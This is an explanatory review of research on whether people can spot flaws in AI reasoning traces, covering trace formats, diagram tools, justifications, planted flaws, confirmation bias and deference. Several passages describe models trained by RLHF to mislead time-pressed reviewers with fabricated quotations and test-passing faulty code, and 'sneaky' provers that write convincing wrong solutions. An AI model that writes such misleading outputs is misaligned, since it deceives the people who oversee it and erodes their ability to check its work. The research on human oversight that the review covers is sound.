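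GPT-5 wrote all the traces, using a different prompting method for each format. The simplest format was a direct answer with little or no working. Another was plain step-by-step text, produced by telling the model to think step by step. The other four formats add some structure. For the bathroom problem, a plan-based trace might begin with a plan to convert both sides to feet and multiply them, and then carry it out. A trace based on subproblems would split the problem into questions, such as how wide the room is and then how long it is, and answer each in turn. A template-based trace would start from a general method for that type of problem and fill in the numbers. The last format presents several separate solutions and selects the answer by vote.

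The problems covered arithmetic, logic and questions that require facts from more than one passage. Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats. They planted a single error in some of the traces, either a wrong calculation or a wrong premise. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they showed people a fairly even mix of flawed and sound work.

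Plain text had a false-alarm rate of 7.7%, compared with 19.2% for plans and 20.8% for subproblems. It also had the highest localisation score, at 95.5%. These percentages are based on small counts.

| Format | Flawed traces flagged | Sound traces flagged | Right step found, out of all flawed traces | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 26 | 92% |
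| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 24 | 92% |
| Several solutions and a vote | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 46 | 90% |
| Plan | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 24 | 88% |
| Subproblems | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 26 | 86% |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 27 | 89% |

The rates of 7.7% and 20.8% represent 2 false alarms in 26 and 5 in 24. Lim and colleagues report no significance tests, but Fisher's exact test, a standard one, gives a p-value of about 0.24, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance. If two more students had flagged a sound plain-text trace, the plain-text rate would have been 15%. Some of these false alarms may not be objections, since the team also counted "I cannot determine" as a flag.

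Plain text also had the lowest hit rate of the six formats, at 91.7%, but the formats differed by only one or two verdicts. Balanced accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. In these results, the format made little difference to whether students could tell flawed traces from sound ones.

The localisation result is stronger. With plain text, 21 of 22 students (95.5%) located the flaw, excluding two who didn't flag any step in a flawed trace. With plans, only 12 of 21 did, and a gap that large would be very unlikely if the formats were equally easy. But with subproblems, 19 of 21 located it, nearly the same share as with plain text, so breaking a solution into parts doesn't always make the flaw harder to find.

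Students may have done badly with plans partly because of the flaws the researchers planted in them. The survey asked students who found the flawed step what kind of error it contained. None of the 12 who found it in a plan-based trace chose the kind the researchers had assigned, compared with 10 of 21 for plain text. This suggests that the planted flaws in the plans were unclear or looked like a different kind of error. A plan can also state a wrong premise that a later step uses, and students could reasonably mark either place.

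### The same problem several times

For the flaw-finding task, each student saw one problem in all six formats. The voting format contained three solutions and the others one each, so a student checked eight traces of the same problem, some flawed and some sound. When two traces gave different answers, the student knew that at least one was wrong without finding a faulty step. This probably helps explain why hit rates were above 90% in every format, and it makes those rates a poor guide to how often people would catch a flaw in a single trace.

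Lim and colleagues randomised the order of the formats, so order should not have favoured any format on average. But the verdicts are not independent. A student who misread the problem might flag every sound version of it, so the five false alarms on plans and the five on subproblems could come partly from the same few people. The comparison of false-alarm rates is therefore even less certain than it appears from the significance test.

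The mix of problems was also unbalanced. For the factual questions, the team planted flaws only in the subproblem and template formats, because these were easy to edit without changing the source passages. Everyone who received a factual question therefore saw a sound plain-text version of it. If the students were evenly split among the three kinds of problem, about 17 of the 26 verdicts behind the 7.7% came from factual questions. If factual questions produced fewer false alarms than the other kinds, that alone could explain plain text's low false-alarm rate.

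The same imbalance affects localisation. Every flawed plain-text trace was about arithmetic or logic, while the flawed subproblem and template traces included factual questions. Comparing plain text with plans avoids this problem because the team planted no flaws in factual questions for either format.

### What people prefer and what they check well

Lim and colleagues conclude that students preferred formats based on plans and subproblems even though plain text served them better. Of the 50 students, 13 chose plans as the most helpful format overall, 11 chose plain text, and 11 chose subproblems. A two-vote lead is too small to show that students preferred plans to plain text.

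Students also answered eight more specific survey questions, such as which format made it easiest to trace the answer back to earlier steps. Across all eight, plain text received 91 votes, plans 87 and subproblems 83. Plain text got the most votes, 16, for making errors easiest to *detect*. For *locating* errors, subproblems got 13 votes and plain text 10, and students also located errors best in these two formats.

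Students were therefore better judges of the formats than the paper's summary suggests. Plans show the clearest mismatch, with the most votes overall but one of the worst localisation scores. But only five students said plans made it easiest to see where the reasoning had gone wrong. People may find a plan helpful for understanding a solution and still realise it is a poor format for finding mistakes.

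In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, students who used the diagram found the most flaws and also gave their layout the highest ratings for understanding, spotting errors and overall satisfaction. But the block layout scored highest on whether students would want to study mathematics with it in future. Each student had used only one layout, so these ratings don't show which one a student would choose after trying all four.

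Neither study found a large group who strongly preferred a layout that made them worse at checking. Still, a developer choosing between layouts should measure how many flaws people find in each. Students in Lim's experiment could easily have favoured plans in a satisfaction survey, even though they located only half of the flaws.

### Do the two experiments conflict?

Plain text came last in Zhou and colleagues' experiment and near the top in Lim's, but the two experiments compared it with different formats. Zhou and colleagues used layouts that kept the same steps and added tools, while the other formats in Lim's experiment changed the text itself without adding tools. Plain steps could easily be better than a plan or a template and still improve with a summary, colours and a diagram.

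The absolute scores are harder to compare. Students reading plain text found the wrong step in 66.1% of solutions in the first experiment, or fewer if that figure covers only flagged solutions, and in 21 of 24 flawed traces (87.5%) in the second. Several differences could explain this:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flawed items | 90% | Just under half |
| Kinds of planted flaw | Nine | Two |
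| Steps per solution | Four to seven | 3.8 on average |
| Layouts seen by each student | One | All six |

The solutions in Lim's experiment are shorter, so students have fewer steps to choose from, and its two kinds of flaw don't include missing steps, which may be harder to locate. Seeing the same problem several times must also have helped. I expect these differences to matter more than the difference between the two groups of students, but neither study can separate their effects.

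A direct test would give each student a different problem each time, with half of the solutions flawed, and would test each tool separately on plain steps and on the rewritten formats. Each student would need to check several sound solutions. At a minute each, 20 solutions would take about as long as a short class, so the experiment would not be expensive.

The timing of the steps may matter less than their arrangement. In *Seeing the reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied how an AI system revealed its reasoning in fact-checking tasks, including after a delay or only on request. They found no significant effect on people's trust, confidence or willingness to follow the advice. None of these measures how many flaws people found.

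### Diagrams for traces with a hundred steps

The solutions in both student experiments fit on a screen. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) designed a system called ReasonDiag for longer traces, with dozens of steps or more than a hundred. They first asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to review a faulty trace and describe their difficulties in an online survey.

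Of the nine users surveyed, one started with the model's plan, another looked for key assumptions and results, and a third searched for errors where the model repeated itself. Several found the trace too long or couldn't connect its conclusions to the earlier statements behind them, especially when the model revised its reasoning. The survey didn't measure how many flaws they found, and nine people recruited for their experience can't represent ordinary users. But their different habits suggest that a layout designed for one way of reading may not suit everyone.

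ReasonDiag first splits a trace into sentences and works out which sentences depend on which. It checks factual claims by searching the web, and it translates logical steps into formulas for a program that tests whether each conclusion follows. Suppose a trace gives 1992 as the launch year of the Hubble Space Telescope, then subtracts that from 2025 to find how many years have passed. The telescope was launched in 1990, but the subtraction is reasonable given the stated date, so only the factual check can find the wrong date.

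The user sees an overview of the whole trace, with suspected errors in red and arcs leading to the steps they affect. A second diagram groups the steps into sections, and clicking a red step shows the evidence against it. The original text is available alongside.

One mathematics student used the system to check a 97-step calculation. She selected the final answer and followed the red path back to a step where the model should have borrowed from the thousands column but had not reduced the digit there. Another user, checking an answer about baseball, noticed that the model had first presented some statistics with phrases such as "I'm not sure" and later treated them as established. A reader could miss that change in plain text if the two statements were far apart.

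The usefulness of the red marks depends on how often they are right. Chen and colleagues had ten people, nine with doctoral-level training, label sentences in 13 of the long traces from He and colleagues' collection. On average, the system flagged 80.1% of the faulty sentences, but only 30.6% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simpler prompt flagged 65.8% of the faulty sentences, and 43.2% of its flags were correct.

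The team favoured catching errors because a user can dismiss a false flag but may never find an error that the system misses. That makes sense if the flags narrow the search. In one trace, however, the published figures imply that 7 of 154 checkable sentences were faulty and that the system flagged at least 127, so a user would still have had to check most of them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to an early sentence that the system wrongly marked as an error, which caused it to flag many later ones.

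In the main evaluation, 16 people from a range of subjects used ReasonDiag on two faulty traces, then rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. Chen and colleagues say the system helps people more than plain text does, but nobody in the evaluation worked with plain text alone. The study also doesn't report how often participants found the errors, and it couldn't have measured how often people reject sound traces because it didn't include any.

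Participants gave the overview a lower rating, 5.44, for how clearly it shows errors spreading through a trace. One said that with many crossing lines it became "impossible to tell which node connects to which". The diagram in Zhou's experiment showed only four to seven steps, so we can't conclude from its success whether a diagram of a hundred steps would help.

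## Whether reading the reasoning helps people judge the answer

Two flatmates want to paint rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50, and they will split the bill equally. One model answers that each pays $100. A reader who sees only that number has to solve the problem to check it, while a reader who sees the steps can look for a mistake in them. The model adds the areas to get 1,150 square feet, calculates 1,150 / 400 = 3.25, rounds up to 4 gallons because shops don't sell part of a gallon, and gets a total of $200. The mistake is in the division. The correct result is 2.875, so they need only 3 gallons and each pays $75.

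The mistake is in the division, which should give 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each flatmate owes $75. The error is visible in the steps, which is why people expect reading them to help. But the steps also contain correct arithmetic and a sensible remark about whole gallons, and a reader who follows them may accept the $100 answer more easily than one who has to work it out. The example comes from *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, in which Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write wrong solutions that look right.

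### The same answers with and without the steps

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether reading a model's reasoning helps people judge its answer. They gave 19 undergraduates competition mathematics problems with a model's proposed answers, half of which were wrong. Each student judged eight answers with no working and eight with the model's full justification, and never saw the same problem twice. The students had up to four minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or a calculator.

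The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. If all 19 students gave all 16 verdicts, that is 127 versus 123 correct out of 152 in each condition, but the appendix lists slightly fewer responses, so a few may be missing. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the justification runs from about 11 percentage points worse to 6 points better. It would probably be wider if it accounted for the same students and problems appearing repeatedly.

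The experiment doesn't show that reading the steps did any harm, and it could easily have missed a modest benefit. A large benefit looks unlikely, at least for students like these. To get into the study, they had to judge model-written solutions correctly on at least five of six test items, and they could evidently solve many of the problems in their heads, so they had little room to improve. People who can't solve the problems themselves have more to gain from a justification, but may also be easier to mislead.

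Zhu and colleagues report only the students' overall accuracy, so the justifications could have made students accept more wrong answers and more right ones, with the two effects nearly cancelling out.

The team gave the same 40 answers to three small commercial AI models and asked each for a yes-or-no verdict. When the models had to respond immediately, their accuracy rose from 55.0% without the justification to 84.8% with it. Zhu and colleagues infer that justifications help more when the rater knows less. This is plausible, but the 55% is largely due to how they chose the 40 answers, which they picked so that quick AI verdicts without a justification would be right on half of them.

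### Four cells with equal weight

Some answers are easy to judge without a justification, so a reviewer's accuracy when given one doesn't show how much it helped. Zhu and colleagues designed a score to account for this. It measures what they call "error verifiability", or how well a justification helps someone tell whether the answer is right.

A rater first judges each answer without seeing the justification. The researchers then sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether this first verdict was correct. Next, a rater judges the answers with the justification, and the researchers calculate the share of correct verdicts in each group. The score is the unweighted average of the four shares.

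Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right. A reviewer who accepts everything has a raw accuracy of 90%, but the score is much lower:

| | First verdict correct | First verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 100% | 100% |
| Answer is wrong | 0% | 0% |

The average is (100% + 100% + 0% + 0%) / 4, or 0.5. A reviewer who rejects everything also gets 0.5. A reviewer who ignores the justification and always repeats the first verdict gets 0.5 too, with 100% in the left-hand column and 0% in the right-hand one. To score well, a reviewer has to correct the first verdicts that were wrong and keep the ones that were right.

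The first two results are the same as for balanced accuracy. The extra split by first verdict stops easy questions from dominating the score. But a cell with three answers counts as much as a cell with 150, so the score can be very unstable when a model makes few mistakes.

### Errors by more accurate models

Zhu and colleagues used this score to compare seven models on five sets of questions. More accurate models tended to score lower. The table gives the results for four of the models on GSM8K, the grade-school problems that several earlier studies also used. Its middle columns show how often the AI raters rejected wrong answers after reading the justification.

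| Model | Answers right | Rejected, if first verdict was correct | Rejected, if first verdict was wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 76.4% | 59.5% | 0.80 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 88.2% | 76.8% | 50.6% | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 | 92.7% | 50.0% | 7.1% | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 26.3% | 7.3% | 0.57 |

When the model's answer was right, raters accepted it at least 89% of the time in both conditions for all four models. Almost all of the difference in score comes from wrong answers. After reading DeepSeek-V3's justifications, raters still rejected only about a quarter of the wrong answers they had spotted without help.

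Stronger models may be better at talking readers into errors, but the comparison has several other possible explanations. Zhu and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each set, so DeepSeek-V3 probably gave only about eight wrong answers on GSM8K, and those eight determine half of its score. A strong model's few mistakes are also likely to be on the hardest or most confusing questions, where any rater would struggle. Some may not be mistakes, since the answer key could be wrong, as it may have been for some of the medical exam questions.

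The raters also reasoned briefly before giving the first verdict but had to answer at once when they saw the justification. Zhu and colleagues chose this combination because it matched the students' verdicts most closely. Some of the drop from the first verdict to the second could therefore come from the raters thinking less, rather than from anything persuasive in the justification.

The pattern has exceptions. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Llama 4 Maverick got 90.3% of answers right and had the highest score of the seven models, 0.83.

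None of these comparisons between models used human reviewers. In the study with 19 students, agreement between the AI raters and the students (kappa) was about 0.5 with the justification and slightly lower without it. If both accepted about half of the answers, a kappa of 0.5 means they disagreed on one answer in four. That agreement is high enough to make the AI results worth following up, but too low to treat them as measurements of people. The figure also comes from one type of problem, while most of the comparisons involve other questions.

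Zhu and colleagues also followed two small open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through successive stages of training. Between the first stage and the last, the verifiability score rose by 0.05 to 0.13 in all eight comparisons (two models on four sets of questions), mostly because raters accepted right answers more often. These results are more favourable than the paper's own conclusion, which is that this training left verifiability flat or made it worse.

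The preference optimisation stage, which trains a model on pairs of responses to write more like the preferred one, is more worrying. After this training, raters were less likely in all eight comparisons to keep rejecting wrong answers they had already spotted, although the drops were only two to six percentage points. In most cases the model also got more questions right, so the remaining wrong answers may have been harder to judge. Still, a drop is what we would expect if readers prefer fluent text and the training makes wrong answers as fluent as right ones.

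### Training a model on people's approval

Researchers had tested that concern on people two years earlier. Many developers train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If the raters overlook a certain kind of mistake, training does not penalize it and may even encourage it.

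In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 35 experienced readers judged answers to questions about long passages, and ten students who knew Python judged programs. The readers saw the passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. The students could write their own tests and run the program. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

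After the model's training, reviewers approved more of its outputs, though the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The table gives the share of wrong outputs reviewers accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the training signal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
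| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first reading experiment, the reviewers' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. They had only two answers to choose from, so they did worse than random guessing.

The reviewers had three minutes per question, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Few people can read that much in three minutes, let alone check an argument against it, so the reviewers had to rely heavily on what the model wrote. Before training, its wrong arguments often had obvious flaws. One began by defending the first answer and ended by defending the second. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and the invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. One reviewer read a fabricated passage about the economics of academic publishing and agreed because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is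 correct."

The programming reviewers had ten minutes and could write tests to check the code, but the model had been trained to pass similar tests. Reviewers in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. After this training, the model's faulty programs often passed every test a reviewer wrote. They were also harder to read, so reviewers depended more on those tests. Reviewers spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes.

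A re-examination has since weakened the claim that ordinary RLHF causes this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), reviewed the code and found what they describe as major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and especially easy for the model to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

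The criticism is mainly about how the model came to write such outputs. The human verdicts still show that reviewers who are short of time accept some wrong arguments much more often than others on the same questions. It is now unclear how often ordinary training produces arguments like these.

### Missing steps are the hardest to notice

Wen and colleagues let the flaws arise from training, so they couldn't control which kind each reviewer saw. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025, later revised), Park, Deng and colleagues planted particular kinds of flaw in otherwise sound reasoning about moral questions. They recruited 800 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Each person judged one item, which consisted of a picture, a short description of a situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

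Suppose the picture shows a man carrying a parcel away from a doorstep and, according to the description, the parcel belongs to his neighbour. Sound reasoning might be that the parcel isn't his, that nothing suggests he has permission to take it, and that taking it is therefore wrong. Reasoning with an omission would lack the step about permission. Reasoning with a contradiction would include the claim that the parcel is the neighbour's and, later, the claim that it is the man's. Reasoning with an invention would include something found in neither the picture nor the description, such as a broken window.

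Participants judged whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", and the table gives the share who said it did. The right verdict is the one that matches the majority view in the data set, which may not be morally correct.

| Reasoning | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (false alarms) | 4% | 27% | 15.5% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 69.0% |
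| Invention | 51% | 78% | 66.3% |

Balanced accuracy was 62% for omissions, 77% for contradictions and 75% for inventions. Guessing would give 50%, so accuracy on omissions was not much better than chance. A reader can catch a contradiction by comparing two statements, and an invented detail by checking it against the picture. To catch an omission, the reader has to work out what the argument needs and notice that it is missing.

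Readers may also fill the gap without noticing it, or think the missing step is too obvious to mention. This is reasonable for most arguments, and mathematicians do much the same when they decide how much a proof can leave out. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of their omissions may have looked like ordinary brevity.

The wording of the question could explain part of the result. Someone might notice the gap about permission but not think of it as a factual or logical *error*. The team found that wording strongly affected an AI judge. It caught 31% of omissions with the question that people had received and 79% when the instructions defined the three kinds of flaw, with a false-alarm rate of 20% both times. When told to look for missing premises, it caught 90% but also flagged half of the sound reasoning. Nobody has run the same comparison on people. Telling reviewers to look for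 missing steps would take almost no effort, but a study that tries it should include plenty of sound reasoning, because false alarms could rise too.

Omissions are probably also common outside the experiment. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the reasoning of six models on similar scenarios, and it found more omissions than contradictions or inventions. An AI made these labels, but two people who reviewed a sample agreed with each other on 92% of it.

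### Agreement with the verdict and a confident tone

The table also shows that people flagged every kind of reasoning less often when it led to the right verdict. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that readers scrutinise reasoning less when they like its conclusion. In the revised version, they add that their data don't show that agreement *causes* people to pay less attention.

Participants who saw a wrong verdict caught more flaws, but they also rejected far more sound reasoning. For each kind of flaw, balanced accuracy differed by no more than three points between right and wrong verdicts. Disagreeing with the verdict therefore seems to have made people more willing to object, but not much better at telling flawed reasoning from sound.

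The 27% false-alarm rate should be read with some caution, though, because the team created these items by pairing reasoning they considered sound with a reversed verdict. Someone who thinks the verdict is plainly wrong could reasonably conclude that the reasoning must have gone wrong somewhere, even if they can't find where.

Participants who missed a flaw in the reasoning reported about as much trust as those who had read sound reasoning. Their average ratings were 3.12 and 3.23, respectively, on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants who flagged the flaw gave an average rating of 1.99.

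Park and colleagues also counted how often someone both missed a flaw and reported high trust or agreement. This happened in 27.5% of cases with an omission, 14.5% with a contradiction and 13.0% with an invention. The rate was about twice as high for omissions because more people missed them. Among those who missed the flaw, the shares reporting high trust or agreement were about 45% for omissions, 47% for contradictions and 39% for inventions, so a missed omission doesn't seem to be any more persuasive than a missed contradiction.

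The team also varied how certain the reasoning sounded, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in the cautious version and "definitely" and "clearly" in the confident one. People reported an error in 50.4% of cautious items, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Agreement and trust hardly changed.

Those percentages for each tone seem to include the sound reasoning. The average across the three kinds of flaw is about 58%, well above the figure for any tone, and it falls to a similar level only when the sound items are included. Some of the drop for the confident tone may therefore be a drop in false alarms, which would be an improvement. But confidence probably does make real flaws harder to notice, because the paper's separate results for each kind of flaw show the strongest effect for omissions. It is hard to tell how large the effect is because each combination of tone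 and flaw involved fewer than 70 people.

If a confident tone hides mistakes, a model could write more cautiously when it is likely to be wrong. Zhu and colleagues tried this with their AI raters, using three measures of a model's confidence to choose which justifications to rewrite in uncertain language. Rewriting only the least confident ones generally worked no better than rewriting all of them or none, and the score usually improved by less than 0.02. The models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong, so the cautious wording was often misplaced.

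### Writing solutions that people can check

A model's solutions can also become hard to check even if it wasn't trained to persuade people. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model only for getting the right answer to grade-school problems. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible.

OpenAI recruited 75 people to judge a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, with 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 verdicts. The reviewers became slower and less accurate as the model writing the solutions was trained further. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on those from less heavily trained models. Some of this may be because they had more to read in the short time allowed.

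To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues set up a contest between a large model that writes solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, that judges them. It runs in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The large model practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for right solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for *wrong* solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
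3. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes these solutions, so it has seen the latest tricks, and the next round begins.

By the end, people judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as those from the original model, and more of the solutions were right. But the model solved fewer problems than the version trained only for right answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The method worked with a verifier about a thousandth of the size of the large model, measured by training compute, but failed when the verifier was ten times smaller than that or as large as the model itself.

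The paper also reports that people found the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds, which would mean that tricks developed against a small model also work on humans. The evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot with ten reviewers, who saw the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue could explain the result even if the solutions got no harder.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model could avoid the legibility tax by turning a finished solution into a readable one. Kim and Lee developed this idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). They first train a solver only to be correct, then leave it unchanged and train a "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a form that a weaker system can check. The solver doesn't have to trade accuracy for readability, because only the translator is trained to make solutions checkable.

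Zhu and colleagues also rewrote finished justifications, without further training, into three versions, one with numbered steps, one more formal, and one shorter and simpler. Changing the style alone did not reliably raise the verifiability score. On GSM8K, all three versions lowered it for all three models tested, by up to 0.08. On the other sets of questions, the effects were small and mixed. This doesn't contradict the gains students got from interactive layouts, because those layouts added tools, and the readers here were AI raters.

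The two methods that worked gave the reader new information. For mathematics, a model compares the solution with several other attempts at the same problem, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the solution to point out the doubtful steps. In the paint problem, another attempt would probably divide 1,150 by 400 correctly, and the rewritten solution could then warn the reader that 3.25 may be wrong. This method raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08 in all six comparisons, mostly by helping raters judge wrong answers. It can't help if every attempt makes the same mistake.

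The comparison method did not work reliably for factual questions, and in one case it lowered the score by 0.07. Other attempts by the same model help little if the model hasn't learned the fact. Zhu and colleagues instead split each justification into separate claims and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mark each one as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. They inserted notes next to the doubtful claims, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09 in all six comparisons.

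Zhu and colleagues tested both methods only on AI raters. A person who reads a note saying that a claim is false may reject the answer without checking anything. That is fine when the note is right, but the experiment doesn't show what readers would do when it is wrong.

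## Reviewers who expect the model to be right

Researchers usually include errors in many of their test items, often half or more, so that they have enough to measure. Someone who uses a good model every day sees far fewer errors and soon comes to expect the next answer to be right.

This expectation can lead reviewers to accept a machine's output too readily. This habit, called automation bias, also affected the physicians. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to look for information that supports what you already believe and to give it more weight. A reviewer who thinks an answer is right may look up only the claims they expect to confirm, or read an ambiguous source as supporting the answer.

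Part of the effect is sound reasoning rather than bias. Suppose a certain kind of odd-looking step appears in 60% of a model's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. What a reviewer should conclude from such a step depends on how often the model is right.

| Share of all answers that are right | Chance that an answer with the odd step is wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 86% |
| 75% | 67% |
| 95% | 24% |

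When the model is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should accept its answer even if a step looks odd, but will then miss every error of this kind.

People also watch a system less closely when it rarely fails. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots and other operators, notes that people whose systems fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study in which people detected more failures when a system was less reliable, although they still did worse than people doing the task by hand.

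### The score to beat

Anyone can match a model's accuracy by accepting all of its answers. This is called deference, and it is a hard baseline to beat. The reviewer from the first worked example catches 60% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound items. Suppose the questions have two choices, so rejecting one answer means choosing the other. If the model is right 75% of the time, the reviewer's accuracy will be 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 60% = 82.5%, which is higher than the model's. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer gets 88.5% and would do better by accepting everything.

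In general, a reviewer's hit rate has to be more than three times the false-alarm rate to beat the accuracy of a model that is right 75% of the time, and more than 19 times for a model that is right 95% of the time. This assumes that a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad. A hospital might reasonably accept many false alarms to catch one dangerous mistake, so a reviewer can still be worth having even when accepting all the model's answers would be more accurate.

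### Questioning a model about an unfamiliar subject

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) tested whether people could do better than deferring to the model on subjects they knew little about. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, an online study website. Each person answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, the constructed language also used in *FindTheFlaws*.

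Participants first gave their own estimate of which answer was right, then questioned GPT-3.5 and gave a final estimate. They spent about seven minutes on a typical question. They could not search the web, but the team taught them some ways to test the model, such as resetting the conversation and asking again to check for contradictions. The team gave each participant four questions, exactly three of which GPT-3.5 answered correctly when asked directly. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time.

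| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Participants before using the model | 55% |
| Participants after using the model | 71% |
| Accepting the model's answer every time | 75% |

Using the model helped a great deal, but participants did significantly worse than if they had always accepted its answer.

Each participant had one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of the 192 (37.5%) ended up with the right answer. Judging from the overall score, they got about 82% of the other questions right. In effect, they caught just over a third of the model's errors and rejected about 18% of its correct answers, for a balanced accuracy of about 60%.

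Even that overstates how well the questioning worked. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, so the participant only had to agree with it. In another 12, the participant made a lucky mistake, broke the rules, already knew the answer or learned nothing useful. That leaves 40 cases, or 21% of the 192, in which participants caught the model in a contradiction or worked out the answer from its replies. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions won't help against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

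On average, participants moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong. The average shift would take someone from 50% confidence in the model's answer to 82% when the answer was right, and to 69% when it was wrong. The conversations therefore gave people only some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. Asking people to consider the opposite view is an established remedy for confirmation bias. The participants who read the arguments finished with 73% of answers right, compared with 69% for the others, but they had not improved significantly more. They did significantly better than the others on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001).

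With about 96 people in each group, an ordinary comparison of two percentages would need a gap of roughly 23 points, such as 49% against 26%, to produce a p-value that small. A gain of that size on a quarter of the questions would raise the overall score by less than six points, which the study could easily miss. Showing both arguments therefore looks promising, although the team had not planned this analysis in advance. The group that saw both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall, probably because they had less confidence in a model that was usually right.

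The team told half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus, which made no significant difference to their accuracy. This was a weak test of whether payment improves accuracy, because the bonus did not depend on a participant's own answers. Participants would receive it only if an AI model that imitated their questioning became at least 10 percentage points more accurate on other questions, and nobody earned it.

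### Twenty minutes of research per answer

Participants in the first study had little chance to check anything, because they had only seven minutes with a chatbot and no other sources. For their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants read a long answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written.

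One question was which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. They differed in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 went through the whole sentence and chose *klaku*, reasoning that *krixa* means "scream". Its research list began with the exact meanings of the two words but also included less useful points, such as whether both options translated "at the funeral" correctly.

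Participants with the list got 73% of answers right, and those without it got 74%. At 20 minutes a question, they would have spent about 1,700 hours in total on research, yet they did no better than if they had accepted every answer. The lists may have been part of the problem, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help a non-expert.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers and averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two others scored 58% or less. Seeing the model's answer may help weak researchers and hold back strong ones by drawing both towards the model's own score. But the team recruited these ten separately, so they may have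 differed from the main groups in other ways.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened among the last 39 participants, who received $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias. They suggest people may have grown more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any of its claims.

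That is plausible, but an unbiased reviewer could do the same. Suppose each long answer contains five claims, all true if the answer is right and exactly one false if it is wrong. A reviewer starts out 75% confident, checks four claims at random and finds them all true. If the answer is wrong, the chance of missing the false claim is only one in five. The reviewer should now be 94% confident, and will sometimes be that confident in a wrong answer. People may also have found web pages that contained the same mistake as GPT-4's answer.

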